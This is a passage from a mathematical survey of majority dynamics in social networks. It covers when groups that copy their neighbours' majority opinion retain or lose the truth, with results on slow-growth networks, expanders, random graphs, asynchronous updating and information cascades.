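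The starting energy is also much higher. When each member has three neighbours, a member's count is one unless all three neighbours agree, and they agree 28% of the time at p = 0.6. A network of a million such people therefore starts with an energy of about 720,000, enough for most of the group to change their minds. If eighteen of them were white and the rest black, the starting energy would be at most 54.

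A network can also lose the truth without a small monopoly. In the elders' network, four group members who all start black keep each other black forever, so a monopoly must include someone from every group, which is about a quarter of the population. Yet three wrong elders are enough to make the final vote wrong, and at p ≈ 0.6245 even an ideal analyst can't reliably recover the truth. The elders' degrees grow with the network, so this isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, but it shows that a proof must do more than rule out small monopolies.

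A proof has to rule out a slow chain reaction. In a network of a million people with three neighbours each, each member's count is at most one, so the energy is at most a million. It can't fall by more than that in total over the first 100 rounds. So in at least one of those rounds, at most 10,000 people (1%) hold a different opinion from the one they held two rounds earlier, and nearly everyone seems to have settled.

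But the remaining 1% could still unsettle the others. If one more person changed their mind each round, the energy could last for hundreds of thousands of rounds, long enough for the change to cross the network. Whether the change began might depend on a few people's initial opinions. In *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs*, Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014) prove that on large random networks with a fixed average degree above one, almost all members reach a cycle of at most two rounds within a fixed time. They qualify this result with "at least temporarily".

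They also ask whether a member's final opinion is local, meaning that the starting opinions within some fixed distance almost always determine it. They ask this about symmetric networks where starting opinions are coin tosses, and their results suggest, but do not prove, that the answer is yes when degrees are bounded. If final opinions were local in every network with bounded degrees and for every p above one half, the conjecture would follow, because an analyst could poll members who are far apart. Their final opinions would be almost independent, and each would be right with probability at least p.

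### Slow growth

One way to exclude distant chain reactions is to limit how quickly the number of people increases with distance. Let nᵣ be the number of people exactly r steps from a given member, and let d be an odd cap on everyone's degree, counting oneself where necessary. Tamuz and Tessler use the weighted sum

M = n₀ + n₁/a + n₂/a² + n₃/a³ + …, where a = (d + 1)/(d − 1).

A network has slow growth if M is finite. It doesn't matter which member we start from, because M is finite either for everyone or for no one.

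The factor a comes from trying to give an infinite network a finite energy. When errors are everywhere, infinitely many neighbour pairs disagree. We can still get a finite total by giving each link a weight that shrinks with its distance from one chosen member. But the weights must not change the outcome of any local majority, or the energy argument no longer applies.

For people with three neighbours, the narrowest majority is two against one. Two light links must therefore outweigh a heavy one, so each person's heaviest link must have less than twice the weight of their lightest. In general, the narrowest majority is (d + 1)/2 against (d − 1)/2, so the ratio must stay below a = (d + 1)/(d − 1). The weights can therefore shrink by almost a factor of a with each step outwards, but not by more. The total weight can be finite only if M is finite.

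| Infinite network | d | People at distance r | a | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Honeycomb | 3 | 3r | 2 | 7 |
| Square grid | 5 | 4r | 1.5 | 25 |
| Tree with three neighbours each | 3 | 3 × 2ʳ⁻¹ | 2 | infinite |

On a line and a square grid, people count their own opinion too to avoid ties, which adds one to d. Grids in any number of dimensions pass the test, because the number of people at distance r grows like a power of r while the divisor grows exponentially. The three-neighbour tree only just fails, because the number of people and the divisor both double with each step, so every distance adds 1.5 to the sum. Trees with more neighbours fail by a wider margin.

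Moran, and later Ginosar and Holzman, proved that on a network with slow growth, everyone eventually keeps one opinion or alternates between the two, whatever the starting opinions. Tamuz and Tessler add that a member's opinion can differ from the one held two rounds earlier at most a × d × M times, which is 42 times on an infinite honeycomb.

On the tree, opinions may never settle into a cycle. In one example, everyone at the same distance from a chosen centre starts with the same opinion. Each person other than the centre has one neighbour closer in and two further out. The two outer neighbours always agree, so the person follows them, and the pattern of opinions moves inwards one step per round. The centre takes on the starting opinion at each distance in turn, and if that sequence is irregular, the centre never settles into any cycle.

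### Areas of agreement that last

Slow growth also makes agreement permanent once it covers a large enough area. Tamuz and Tessler prove that if everyone within a certain fixed distance of a member agrees in some round, that member never changes their mind again.

This follows from the weighted energy centred on that member. Everyone nearby agrees now and, except at the edge of the area, will still agree in the next round, so the nearby links contribute nothing. The distant links have very little weight, so the total energy is below one. The member's own links have weight one, so a change from the member's opinion of two rounds earlier would lower the energy by at least one, which is impossible when the total is already below one.

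On a honeycomb, the theorem's condition is met at a distance of 11, which takes in 199 people, but a group of six can be enough. If the six people around a single cell agree, they will never change their opinion, because each has two of their three neighbours in the cell. The theorem is useful because it also holds for irregular networks that grow no faster than the honeycomb.

No agreeing area on the three-neighbour tree is large enough to be safe. Suppose everyone within 1,000 steps of the centre is right and everyone beyond is wrong. The people at the edge of this area each have one neighbour further in and two further out, so they switch. The next layer in switches in the following round, and after 1,001 rounds the centre is wrong too.

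Tamuz and Tessler use permanent agreement to prove a version of their conjecture for slow growth and high initial accuracy. They cap how many neighbours each person has and how many people there are at each distance, with the distance limits chosen so that their weighted sum is finite. Every sequence of growing networks within these limits then retains the information if p is above some value p₀ that depends on the limits.

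For networks that grow no faster than the honeycomb, the proof works when p is above about 99.66%. At that accuracy, 199 people all start out right more than half the time, so each member is more likely than not to start right and stay right. These events are independent for two members whose surrounding areas don't overlap. An analyst can take the majority of the final opinions of many such members, and larger networks have more of them.

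The published theorem is about retention, but by the same reasoning the ordinary final vote is reliable. In a large network, it is almost certain that more than half the members will be permanently right, because each member's surroundings overlap with those of only a limited number of others.

An initial accuracy of 99.66% is a severe requirement for a group whose members are supposed to need one another's help. The proof needs it because it relies only on areas that are entirely right at the start, and doesn't use the many people who become right through copying. But the theorem needs no symmetry, so it covers networks in which everyone is the only person of their type, where the theorem of Mossel and colleagues on social types gives no useful guarantee.

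### Any accuracy above one half

Tamuz and Tessler prove retention at every p above one half for infinite networks that have slow growth and only a finite number of social types, such as an infinite grid. The final opinions on these networks reveal the truth with certainty.

The theorem still holds if we remove links at random, as long as the procedure treats symmetric positions alike and we keep an infinite connected part. For example, we could cut each link of a square grid with probability 10% and keep the infinite piece that remains. This piece is no longer exactly symmetric, but the symmetry of the random procedure is enough for the proof.

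Here is how the proof works on an infinite grid at p = 0.6.

1. Everyone settles eventually, and there are only finitely many types. So there is an even-numbered round T by which any given member has reached their final opinion, except with probability below 1 in 23,100.
2. After T rounds, a member's opinion depends only on starting opinions within T steps. Members more than 2T steps apart therefore hold independent opinions, given the truth, and each is right with probability at least 0.6.
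3. The analyst chooses 231 members who are this far apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of their opinions in round T is wrong with probability at most 1%.
4. The probability that any of the 231 has not settled by round T is also at most 1%. So the majority of their final opinions is wrong at most 2% of the time.

The analyst can make the error as small as desired by choosing more members and a later round, because an infinite network always has more members who are far enough apart.

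The proof uses slow growth only to ensure that everyone settles. Benjamini and colleagues later showed that random starting opinions settle with probability one on a large class of symmetric infinite networks, even without slow growth. They replace the total energy, which is infinite, with the average energy per member. The class includes regular trees, so the irregular patterns described above exist but almost never arise by chance. Together, the two results imply that infinite regular trees also retain the information at every p above one half.

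Opinions that start at random may never settle if there is no limit on how many neighbours a person can have. Benjamini and colleagues describe a network made of levels, each about twice the size of the one before. Each person is a neighbour of everyone else in their own level and the two adjacent levels, so most of their neighbours are in the next, larger level. After the first round, each level is unanimous, and from then on it copies the next larger level. If the starting opinions are coin tosses, new random opinions keep reaching the smallest level forever. Benjamini and colleagues conjecture that this can't happen when the number of neighbours is bounded.

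Even in this network, people reach the truth when p is above one half. The levels grow so quickly that only finitely many of them are wrong after the first round. Once those errors have passed down to the lowest level, everyone is right from then on.

The first step of the proof is the main obstacle to extending it to all finite networks with bounded degrees. Without symmetry or some other restriction, there may be no single round by which most members have settled for good in every network of the sequence. Settling might take longer and longer as the networks grow, and the opinions of members far apart might then depend on the same starting opinions.

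### Pockets that preserve the truth

Some networks retain the information even though most of their structure is unrestricted. Tamuz and Tessler describe a pocket of people whom the rest of the network can't influence for more than a round. They use it to show that opinions can always settle even in a network without slow growth, and it also helps explain why their conjecture is plausible.

When everyone has three neighbours, the pocket consists of six people, split into two sides of three. Each person is a neighbour of all three people on the other side, except that one person on each side, the contact, has a neighbour outside the pocket instead of the other contact. In the first round, the two non-contacts on each side adopt the other side's majority opinion. In the second round, each contact has two neighbours in the pocket who agree, so the outside neighbour can't change the majority,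 and everyone adopts the majority of their own side's starting opinions. The sides then swap opinions every round, so each side's original majority returns in every even round.

At p = 0.6, each side's majority is right with probability 64.8%, independently of the other side and of all the other pockets. An analyst who knows where the pockets are can ignore everyone else and take a majority across the pockets. So if the number of pockets grows without limit, the network retains the information at every p above one half, no matter how the other members are connected. The final vote could still be wrong if the pockets contain only a small share of the group.

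A group that disproved the conjecture would therefore have to contain few such pockets. Its members would have to remain open to influence from far away, even though each listens to only a few people.

Tamuz and Tessler ask whether the final opinions can fail to reveal the truth on any infinite network, for any p above one half. They suggest that the absence of finite monopolies may be a sign that the answer is no when growth is slow. Their theorem on high accuracy confirms this for p close enough to one, if the same slow-growth limit applies around every member. As of December 2026, neither this question nor the conjecture about finite networks appears to have been settled. Recent work such as *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (2026) studies random networks, while the conjecture concerns every network with bounded degrees, including any designed to make copying fail.

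## When does the whole group come to agree on the truth?

Under majority dynamics, whether a group agrees is separate from whether it is right. In Berger's networks, the whole group can agree on the wrong answer. On a large ring at p = 0.6, about a third of the members stay wrong forever, but the final vote is almost certainly right. The elders' network can end up divided and wrong. A complete network with an odd number of members does best, because in the first round everyone in effect counts the same votes and adopts the result of a direct vote.

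When the whole group agrees on the truth, nobody needs to hold a vote to find it. Full agreement requires more than a reliable final vote, because the wrong opinion must not persist anywhere in the network.

### Clusters that hold out

Suppose four people are all neighbours of one another, and each has at most three other neighbours. If all four start wrong, each always has at least three wrong neighbours and at most three right ones, so none of them ever switches. At p = 0.6, all four start wrong with probability 2.6%. In a network with 1,000 separate clusters of this kind, about 26 will stay wrong forever, and the probability that none does is below 1 in 100 billion.

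The same is true of any set of people who each have at least half of their neighbours inside the set. Such sets are common when people have few neighbours. Benjamini and colleagues studied random networks in which everyone has exactly four neighbours, and proved that a large one almost certainly never reaches unanimity if p is below two thirds. This is because a closed loop of people who all start out wrong can stay wrong, since each has two wrong neighbours on the loop and faces at worst a tie. When more than a third of the members start out wrong, some of them form a connected piece that contains a fixed share of the whole group and almost certainly includes such loops.

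The group's vote is still reliable in these networks, at least after any fixed number of rounds, because the errors of members who are far apart average out.

### Why errors shrink on an expander

An expander has no small clusters that can hold out. As before, let σ be the second eigenvalue divided by the degree d. In a set that contains a share s of the group, members have on average at most (s + σ)d neighbours inside the set. Each member of a cluster that holds out needs at least d/2 neighbours inside it, so the cluster must contain at least a share ½ − σ of the group.

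Mossel and colleagues use this property to prove that the whole group can learn the truth. Their theorem concerns ever larger networks in which everyone has d neighbours, and it has two conditions:

- σ is at most 3/16. Large random regular networks almost certainly meet this condition if everyone has at least 114 neighbours.
- 2p − 1, the difference between a member's chances of starting out right and wrong, is at least c/√d, where c is a constant.

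Under these conditions, the probability that everyone ends up right tends to one as the network grows. Here is how the proof works when d is odd, which rules out ties.

1. In the first round, each member sees d independent opinions. The right ones lead by at least c√d on average, while the random variation in this lead is only about √d. If c is 2, for example, about 98% of the members see a right majority.
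2. Anyone who is wrong in the next round must have more wrong neighbours than right ones now. Together, next round's wrong members therefore have more links to people who are now wrong than to people who are now right. But in an expander, the number of links between two sets is roughly proportional to their sizes, so if most people are right, only a few members can have mostly wrong neighbours. If the right answer leads by αn, at most 2σ²n/α² members are wrong in the next round.
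3. Once the lead is at least 4σn, this limit is n/8. The lead in the next round is then at least 3n/4, which is again at least 4σn because σ is at most 3/16. So at most an eighth of the group is wrong in any later round.
4. The process ends in a cycle of one or two rounds, so at most a quarter of the group is ever wrong during the cycle. These people have on average at most (¼ + σ)d neighbours among themselves, which is at most 7d/16. If there are any such people, at least one of them has a majority of neighbours who are right in every round of the cycle. That person would then always be right too, which is a contradiction, so nobody is wrong.

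The same link-counting argument also shows how quickly errors disappear. If a share w of the group is wrong, the wrong share in the next round is at most σ²w/(½ − w)². Suppose a million people have 1,000 neighbours each in a random regular network, and 300,000 of them start out wrong. Then at most 30,000 are wrong after one round, 543 after two, 8 after three and none after four. These limits hold wherever the wrong members are in the network, so they also cover the worst-case minorities discussed earlier.

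The second condition may be stricter than necessary. Mossel and colleagues show that if the network's shortest closed loop gets longer as the network grows, 2p − 1 can be much smaller than 1/√d. It can shrink like any fixed power of 1/d if d is large enough. This follows from a theorem by Kanoria and Montanari about infinite trees.

### How a small lead grows in a random network

In a random network, each pair of people is linked independently with the same probability. Most research on these networks assumes that each starting opinion is a coin toss (p = ½). Neither opinion is then the true one, so researchers study whether everyone adopts the opinion that starts ahead. This is harder than the jury setting because the starting lead is much smaller. Among a million people, coin tosses typically produce a lead of about 1,000, whereas at p = 0.6 the right answer leads by about 200,000.

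Benjamini and colleagues give a rough argument for how such a lead grows. Suppose one opinion leads by L in a group of n people with average degree d. Among a typical member's neighbours, it leads by dL/n on average, with a random variation of about √d. If dL/n is much smaller than √d, the member is only slightly more likely to see the leading opinion ahead than behind. The difference between the two probabilities is about √(2/π) · √d · L/n. When we add this up over all n members, the lead in the next round is about

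0.8 × √d × L.

The lead therefore grows by a factor of about √d per round. For a million people with an average degree of 100, this factor is about 8, and a lead of 1,000 grows as follows:

| Round | Lead | Share holding the leading opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50.05% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 50.4% |
| 2 | 64,000 | 53.2% |
| 3 | 475,000 | 74% |
| 4 | almost 1,000,000 | everyone, or all but a few |

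In the third round the growth slows slightly, because the lead is no longer small compared with n/√d. Chance changes the lead by about 1,000 in the first round, but this is small compared with 8,000.

The argument assumes that each member's neighbours are chosen afresh in every round, which Benjamini and colleagues acknowledge is its weak point. The assumption is justified in the first round, since the starting opinions don't depend on the links. After that round, your neighbours' opinions depend partly on who their neighbours are, including you.

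### From √n neighbours to any power of n

In 2014, Benjamini and colleagues proved that if the average degree is at least a large enough multiple of √n, then with probability at least 0.4, everyone holds the initial majority opinion after four rounds. They also conjectured that if the average degree tends to infinity, however slowly, then almost everyone ends up agreeing, with probability tending to one.

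In *Resolution of a Conjecture on Majority Dynamics* (2019), Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai raised the probability from 0.4 to as close to one as desired, if the average degree is a large enough multiple of √n. They showed that, except in the rare starts where the lead is much smaller than √n, almost everyone adopts the leading opinion within two rounds and the rest adopt it within two more.

*A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs* (Kim and Tran, 2025) explains why the dependence between links and opinions made it difficult to take d below √n. Once the lead reaches about n/√d, the leading opinion wins no matter which members hold it, so the proof can ignore the dependence. Until then, the proof has to follow the lead directly. A lead that starts at √n grows to about √n · d^(k/2) after k rounds, which reaches n/√d only if d is at least about n^(1/(k+1)).

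| Rounds that the proof follows directly | Average degree needed | For a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| 2 | n^(1/3) | 100 |
| 3 | n^(1/4) | 32 |

The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the requirements compare.

Chakraborti, Kim, Lee and Tran were the first to prove unanimity for average degrees below √n. In an earlier paper, also called *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, they followed the lead for two rounds and proved unanimity within six rounds for average degrees down to about n^(2/5) log n. They compared two versions of the same start, one exactly balanced and one in which about √n randomly chosen people had switched sides, and tracked the effect of the switch. Kim and Tran refined this method and came within a logarithmic factor of its natural limit, n^(1/3). *A New Bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs*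 (Jaffe, 2025) removed that factor.

In *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (September 2026), Goel and Sah proved that if the average degree is at least n^ε for some fixed ε above zero, then everyone ends up with the same opinion, with probability tending to one. This takes at most a constant times 1/ε rounds. When the average degree is about n^(1/3), as in the example above, their theorem guarantees unanimity after eight rounds in large enough networks, while the rough argument gives about five.

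Their proof can track the lead for any fixed number of rounds. It groups members by their full history of opinions, so there are two groups at the start, four after one round and eight after two. A member's next opinion depends only on how many neighbours they have in each group, so the proof reveals only these numbers and treats the rest of the network as still random. Formulas for counting networks with given numbers of links then make it possible to predict the next round.

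Goel and Sah show that the starting lead helps the leading opinion in every group, whatever its members' history. This rules out the main danger, which is that gains in some groups and losses in others would cancel out. Once the lead is large enough, the number of people who still disagree shrinks by a factor of order d in each round.

One version of the theorem gives a single minimum network size that works for every average degree from n^ε up to that of a complete network. The paper only sketches the proof, but it comes with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

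### Where the conjecture is still open

The conjecture remains open when the average degree tends to infinity more slowly than every power of n, as (log n)² does. It predicts only near-unanimity because complete unanimity is almost impossible when the average degree is below log n, since some people have no neighbours and never change their minds. Among a million people with an average degree of 10, about 45 have no neighbours, and at p = 0.6 about 18 of these will always be wrong.

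Tran and Vu (2023), in *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon*, ran simulations close to this limit, with 10,000 people who started exactly evenly divided. (The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2.) Some runs ended with almost everyone in agreement, apart from a few people without neighbours. In others, the group alternated forever between two nearly even splits, but this alternation was rare once the average degree reached about 14. Tran and Vu suspect that some special structure in the network causes it, but they don't know what that structure is.

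Benjamini and colleagues conjecture that if the average degree stays bounded as the network grows and opinions start as coin tosses, the group ends up almost evenly divided. After a fixed number of rounds, most members' opinions depend on only a limited number of coin tosses, and members who are far apart depend on different ones. They proved that the group is almost evenly split at the time when almost everyone has at least temporarily settled into a cycle. They also suggest that agreement may start only when the average degree is high enough that the network no longer looks like a tree around each member.

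When p is well above one half, we should expect an uneven split. Tran and Vu also simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 7,000 started with one opinion and 3,000 with the other, at average degrees from 1 to 10. The minority in the main connected part of the network shrank roughly exponentially as the average degree rose. At a bounded average degree, some people will always be wrong, but there may be very few of them.

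### The power of few

In a dense random network, a very small lead is enough to convert everyone. Tran and Vu (2020), in *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks*, considered networks of at least 300 people in which each pair is linked with probability one half. They proved that if one side starts with at least 12 more people than the other, it wins everyone over within four rounds with probability at least 90%. A lead of 12 is enough however large the group is, an effect Tran and Vu call the "power of few".

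Berkowitz and Devlin (2020), in *Central Limit Theorem for Majority Dynamics*, showed that even a lead of three gives the larger side at least a 51% chance of converting everyone. Sah and Sawhney (2021), in *Majority Dynamics*, then found the exact probability in the limit of large networks:

| Starting lead | Probability of converting everyone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 99% |

These figures are for a link probability of one half. Tran and Vu had earlier simulated 10,000 contests between 5,001 people and 4,999. The larger side won 94.2% of them, usually in three rounds.

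The first round explains these numbers. When the average degree is n/2, a typical member is slightly more likely to see the leading opinion ahead among their neighbors, and a lead of L grows to about 0.8 × L × √n on average, with random variation of about √n. A starting lead of one therefore puts the average new lead 0.8 standard deviations above a tie, so under a normal distribution the new lead is positive 79% of the time. Both the average and the random variation grow like √n, so the size of the group cancels out. Sah and Sawhney proved that whichever side is ahead after the first round almost certainly wins by the third.

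If six randomly chosen people in an evenly divided group change sides, everyone will usually end up agreeing with them. Tran and Vu note that in a large population, clerical errors would hide a difference this small, so two communities that look identical could reach opposite conclusions.

But near-ties almost never occur when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, the right answer leads by about 2,000 votes in a group of 10,000, and this lead typically varies by only about 100. The same amplification that lets 12 votes decide a near-tie then favours the right answer.

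It also differs from the influence of the elders or Berger's eighteen, who matter because of their positions in the network and can outweigh thousands of others. In a dense random network, it doesn't matter which six people they are, and they have influence only because everyone else is evenly divided.

In sparser networks, the lead has to be larger. After one round, a lead of L becomes about 0.8 × √d × L, while the random variation is still about √n, so L must be at least of order √(n/d) for the leading side to be likely to win. Tran and Vu conjecture that a lead of this order is enough whenever the average degree d is above log n by some fixed percentage. Sah and Sawhney's theorem proves this only for dense networks. For sparser ones, Tran and Vu proved in 2023 that a lead of 20n/d is enough, and Kim and Tran, and also Jaffe, have since proved that smaller leads suffice.

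At initial accuracy p, the right answer leads by about (2p − 1)n. This exceeds even the 2023 bound of 20n/d when the average degree d is above 20/(2p − 1), which is 100 at p = 0.6. Since log n eventually exceeds any fixed number, everyone in a large enough random network almost certainly ends up right for every fixed p above one half, as long as the average degree stays above log n by a fixed percentage. Zehmakan had already proved this, even for accuracies that approach one half as the network grows, and the newer results allow them to approach it faster.

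Tran and Vu also considered people who don't check their network every day. Each person is active with a fixed probability on any given day, sees only the neighbours who are also active, and then updates with another fixed probability. A large enough lead still converts everyone, but the proven upper bound on the number of days grows like log n, even in dense networks.

### When people mostly meet those who agree with them

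In all these random networks, the links don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (Dumitriu, Ju and Wang, July 2026) studies communities made up of people who currently agree. A new network replaces the old one before every round. Two people who currently agree are linked with probability a(log n)/n, and two who disagree are linked with the lower probability b(log n)/n, where a > b > 1.

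Dumitriu and colleagues proved that the initial majority almost certainly still wins, provided its lead is much larger than √(n/log n). At any fixed p above one half, the lead is far larger, so everyone ends up right, though it may take a very long time.

To see why, suppose a = 8 and b = 2, so that people are four times as likely to meet any given person who agrees with them as any given person who disagrees. If 60% of the group starts out right, a wrong member meets on average 3.2 log n people who are wrong and only 1.2 log n who are right. Almost all wrong members therefore stay wrong in the first round. A few meet mostly people who are right and switch, while right members are even less likely to meet mostly people who are wrong, so the right answer slowly gains ground.

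If w is the share of the group that starts out wrong, the number of rounds needed is about n^I, where

I = (√(aw) − √(b(1 − w)))².

This holds as long as wrong members meet more wrong people than right ones on average. In the example, I is about 0.48. For a million people, that gives roughly 800 rounds, ignoring lower-order factors. If more than 80% had started out right, wrong members would meet mostly right people from the beginning, and three rounds would be enough.

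The correct majority wins in this model because the links between members change every round. A member who is wrong may have mostly wrong neighbours in one round, but will eventually have mostly correct ones. On a fixed network with the same majority, that member would keep the same neighbours, and the wrong minority could persist forever.

Fixed communities are less of a danger when starting opinions are independent of the network, as in the jury setting. A large community then starts with nearly the same correct majority as the whole group, and only small clusters, like the four friends above, are likely to be entirely wrong by chance.

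## What changes when people update one at a time?

In a dense random network, where each pair has a link with probability one half, everyone almost certainly ends up right if all members update at the same time. If people instead speak one at a time, and nobody has said anything beforehand, the same network can agree on the wrong answer. Mohan and Prałat (2023) show in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs* that at p = 0.6 this happens at least 10% of the time, however large the network is. The failure occurs only when people both speak one at a time and start from silence.

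### Two models with one name

Two different models are called "asynchronous majority dynamics". In Tamuz and Tessler's version, every member holds a visible opinion from the outset, which we can call a visible start. Members then update at random times, each adopting the majority opinion of their neighbours.

*Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) studies the other version, which we can call a silent start. Everyone has a starting opinion, which is right with probability p, but keeps it private at first. At each step, a randomly chosen member announces the majority opinion among the neighbours who have already spoken. If there is a tie, or no neighbour has spoken yet, the member announces their own starting opinion. Members can be chosen again later and change their announcement.

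When everyone updates at once, it makes almost no difference whether starting opinions are hidden. Nobody has heard anything in the first round, so all members announce their own starting opinions, and all opinions are visible from then on. The one-at-a-time results described earlier, including those where an adversary chooses the order, all assume that opinions are visible from the start.

Announcements settle in the second model too, although the proof needs a modified count of disagreements. Feldman and colleagues count one point for each member who is silent or contradicts their own starting opinion, and two points for each link whose ends disagree or include a silent member. When someone switches to follow a majority, the points for links fall by at least two and the points for members rise by at most one. When someone returns to their starting opinion in a tie, the points for links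 stay the same and the points for members fall by one. Each change therefore lowers the total by at least one point, so a network with n members and L links can have at most n + 2L changes.

### The star and the complete network

The two models give opposite results on the star and the complete network. The following calculation is for a star with 1,001 outer members, p = 0.6 and a visible start.

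1. The hub starts wrong with probability 1 − p = 0.4. If it starts right, outer members who wake copy the right answer, and the hub almost certainly sees a right majority whenever it wakes.
2. Suppose the hub starts wrong. Every outer member who wakes before the hub copies the wrong answer. Let u be the share of outer members who have done so when the hub first wakes. The hub is equally likely to have any place in the order of first wakings, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one.
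3. Among the outer members who have not woken, a share of about p is right. The hub therefore sees a right majority only if p(1 − u) is more than one half, which means that u is below 1 − 1/(2p), or one sixth.
4. So the hub wakes too late with probability 1/(2p), or five sixths. It then keeps the wrong answer, the remaining outer members copy it, and everyone ends up wrong.

The probability of a wrong result is therefore about (1 − p)/(2p), or one third when p = 0.6, and it doesn't shrink as the star grows. The group ends up unanimous whether it is right or wrong, so even an analyst who knows the network can't recover the truth. Under synchronous updating, the same star passes both tests.

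This problem doesn't arise on the complete network when people can see one another's starting opinions. As in the earlier example of 1,001 people, the starting majority can only grow, whatever order people update in, so everyone ends up with the opinion that would have won a direct vote.

On the complete network with a silent start, everyone ends up with the first speaker's opinion. The first speaker has heard nobody, so they announce their own starting opinion. The second speaker copies that announcement, the third hears two identical announcements and copies them, and so on. The shared opinion is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p, or 40%.

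The star now succeeds. An outer member's only neighbour is the hub, so anyone who speaks before the hub announces their own starting opinion. If k outer members do so, the hub announces the majority of their k independent opinions, using its own to break a tie. After that, every outer member who updates copies the hub, so the majority that agrees with it can only grow.

The hub goes wrong with probability 40% if k is 0 or 1, 35.2% if k is 2 or 3, 31.7% if k is 4 or 5, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)² over all values of k, which is 12 at p = 0.6. The 1,002 values of k from 0 to 1,001 are equally likely, so the probability that everyone ends up wrong is about 12/1,002, or 1.2%. With a million outer members, it is about 12 in a million.

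| Start | Star, 1,001 outer members | Complete network, 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | wrong 33% of the time | wrong less than 2 times in a billion |
| Silent | wrong 1.2% of the time | wrong 40% of the time |

With a visible start, all the information is there, but people can overwrite it before anyone has counted it. With a silent start, people may copy others before revealing what they know themselves. Feldman and colleagues call the first problem information loss and the second information suppression, and point out that both can occur in their model.

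The complete network also shows that large social types give no protection after a silent start. All its members are of the same type, but for any given order of speaking, the first speaker has an influence of one and everyone else has none.

For visible starts, some of the positive results for synchronous updating still hold when people update one at a time. Tamuz and Tessler prove that their theorems on networks with bounded degrees also hold for random clocks. Their limit on how often a member can change opinion doubles, from 42 times to 84 on an infinite honeycomb. Schoenebeck and Yu proved in 2018 that complete networks and dense random networks reach agreement in a number of steps proportional to n log n, for a family of majority-like rules in which every member starts with an opinion.

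### Information cascades

What happens in the silent complete network resembles an information cascade, which economists have studied since the early 1990s. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which people do best to ignore their own private information when they act. In the paper's basic model, people speak once each, in a fixed order, after hearing everyone before them. They are fully rational, so they work out what each earlier announcement reveals.

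The first speaker announces their own opinion. If the second speaker privately agrees, they announce the same answer. If they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin. When the first two announcements agree, they outweigh the third speaker's private opinion, so the third speaker follows them regardless. The third announcement therefore reveals nothing new, and the fourth speaker and everyone after them follow too. When the first two announcements differ, they cancel out, and the third speaker is in the same position as the first.

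At p = 0.6, the first two speakers both announce the right answer with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.48, and both announce the wrong one with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28. Otherwise the process starts again. The eventual cascade is therefore right with probability 0.48/0.76, or 63.2%. The general formula is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

Rational listeners thus do only about three percentage points better than people who all copy the first speaker. They would do better if everyone who found the evidence balanced announced their own opinion instead of tossing a coin. A cascade would then need two private opinions that really agreed, and it would be right with probability 0.36/0.52, or 69.2%.

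A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first speaker is right 61% of the time and everyone else 60%. The second speaker has reason to follow the first even when they privately disagree, and so does everyone after them. The group's accuracy falls to 61%, from 63.2% when everyone is right 60% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which limits this kind of influence.

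Rational cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows that the crowd's choice rests on one or two private opinions, so a single new piece of public evidence can break the cascade, even after a million people have joined it. When people copy the majority instead, they count each copied choice as a full vote, so an error in the complete network becomes harder to correct with every person who repeats it.

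### Sparse expanders

To avoid a cascade, a network needs many people who speak before they have heard much. To reach agreement, it also needs to spread the right answer once a majority has formed. Feldman and colleagues proved that the whole group almost certainly ends up right after a silent start if the network meets two conditions:

- No member has more than d neighbours, where d stays fixed as the network grows.
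- The second eigenvalue relative to the degree, σ, is at most (p − ½)/6. (If degrees differ, the theorem uses a version of σ that adjusts for them.)

At p = 0.6, the second condition requires σ to be at most 1/60. Large random regular networks almost certainly meet it if everyone has at least 14,400 neighbours, compared with 114 for the corresponding condition under synchronous updating. So these networks are sparse only because the number of neighbours per person doesn't grow with the population. The bound on the probability of failure also shrinks extremely slowly, like 1/(log log n)².

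The proof has two stages, and each uses one of the conditions.

1. The first stage lasts until most members have spoken. For any given order of speaking, each announcement is a fair and monotone result of the starting opinions, so by the lemma of Mossel and colleagues it is right with probability at least p. To show that errors average out, the proof traces each announcement back to the people who could have affected it. When nobody has many neighbours, this set is still small at the end of the first stage. Two randomly chosen members almost certainly have separate sets, so their announcements are independent, and a clear majority is right.
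2. In the second stage, expansion protects this majority. The members who would announce the wrong answer if they woke now have at most half as many links in total as those who are currently wrong or silent. Counted by links, changes towards the right answer are therefore at least twice as likely as changes away from it. The lead moves like a gambler's winnings in a favourable game, and it almost certainly reaches unanimity before it falls back to a dangerous level.

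The complete network shows why expansion alone is not enough. It is an excellent expander, but everyone hears the first speaker.

Limiting the average number of neighbours isn't enough either. Feldman and colleagues describe a network in which 200,000 people all know one another and each also has 1,000 followers who know nobody else. The followers make up 99.9% of the network, so the average member has only about 200 neighbours. The first of the 200,000 to speak has probably heard from no one. The second has probably heard only the first, and copies them. By the time a person's followers begin to speak, many more of the 200,000 have already repeated the first opinion. With probability at least one third, all 200,000 copy the first of them to speak, and their followers then copy them. Everyone ends up wrong with probability at least (1 − p)/3, or 13% at p = 0.6. The same holds for larger versions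 with the same proportions.

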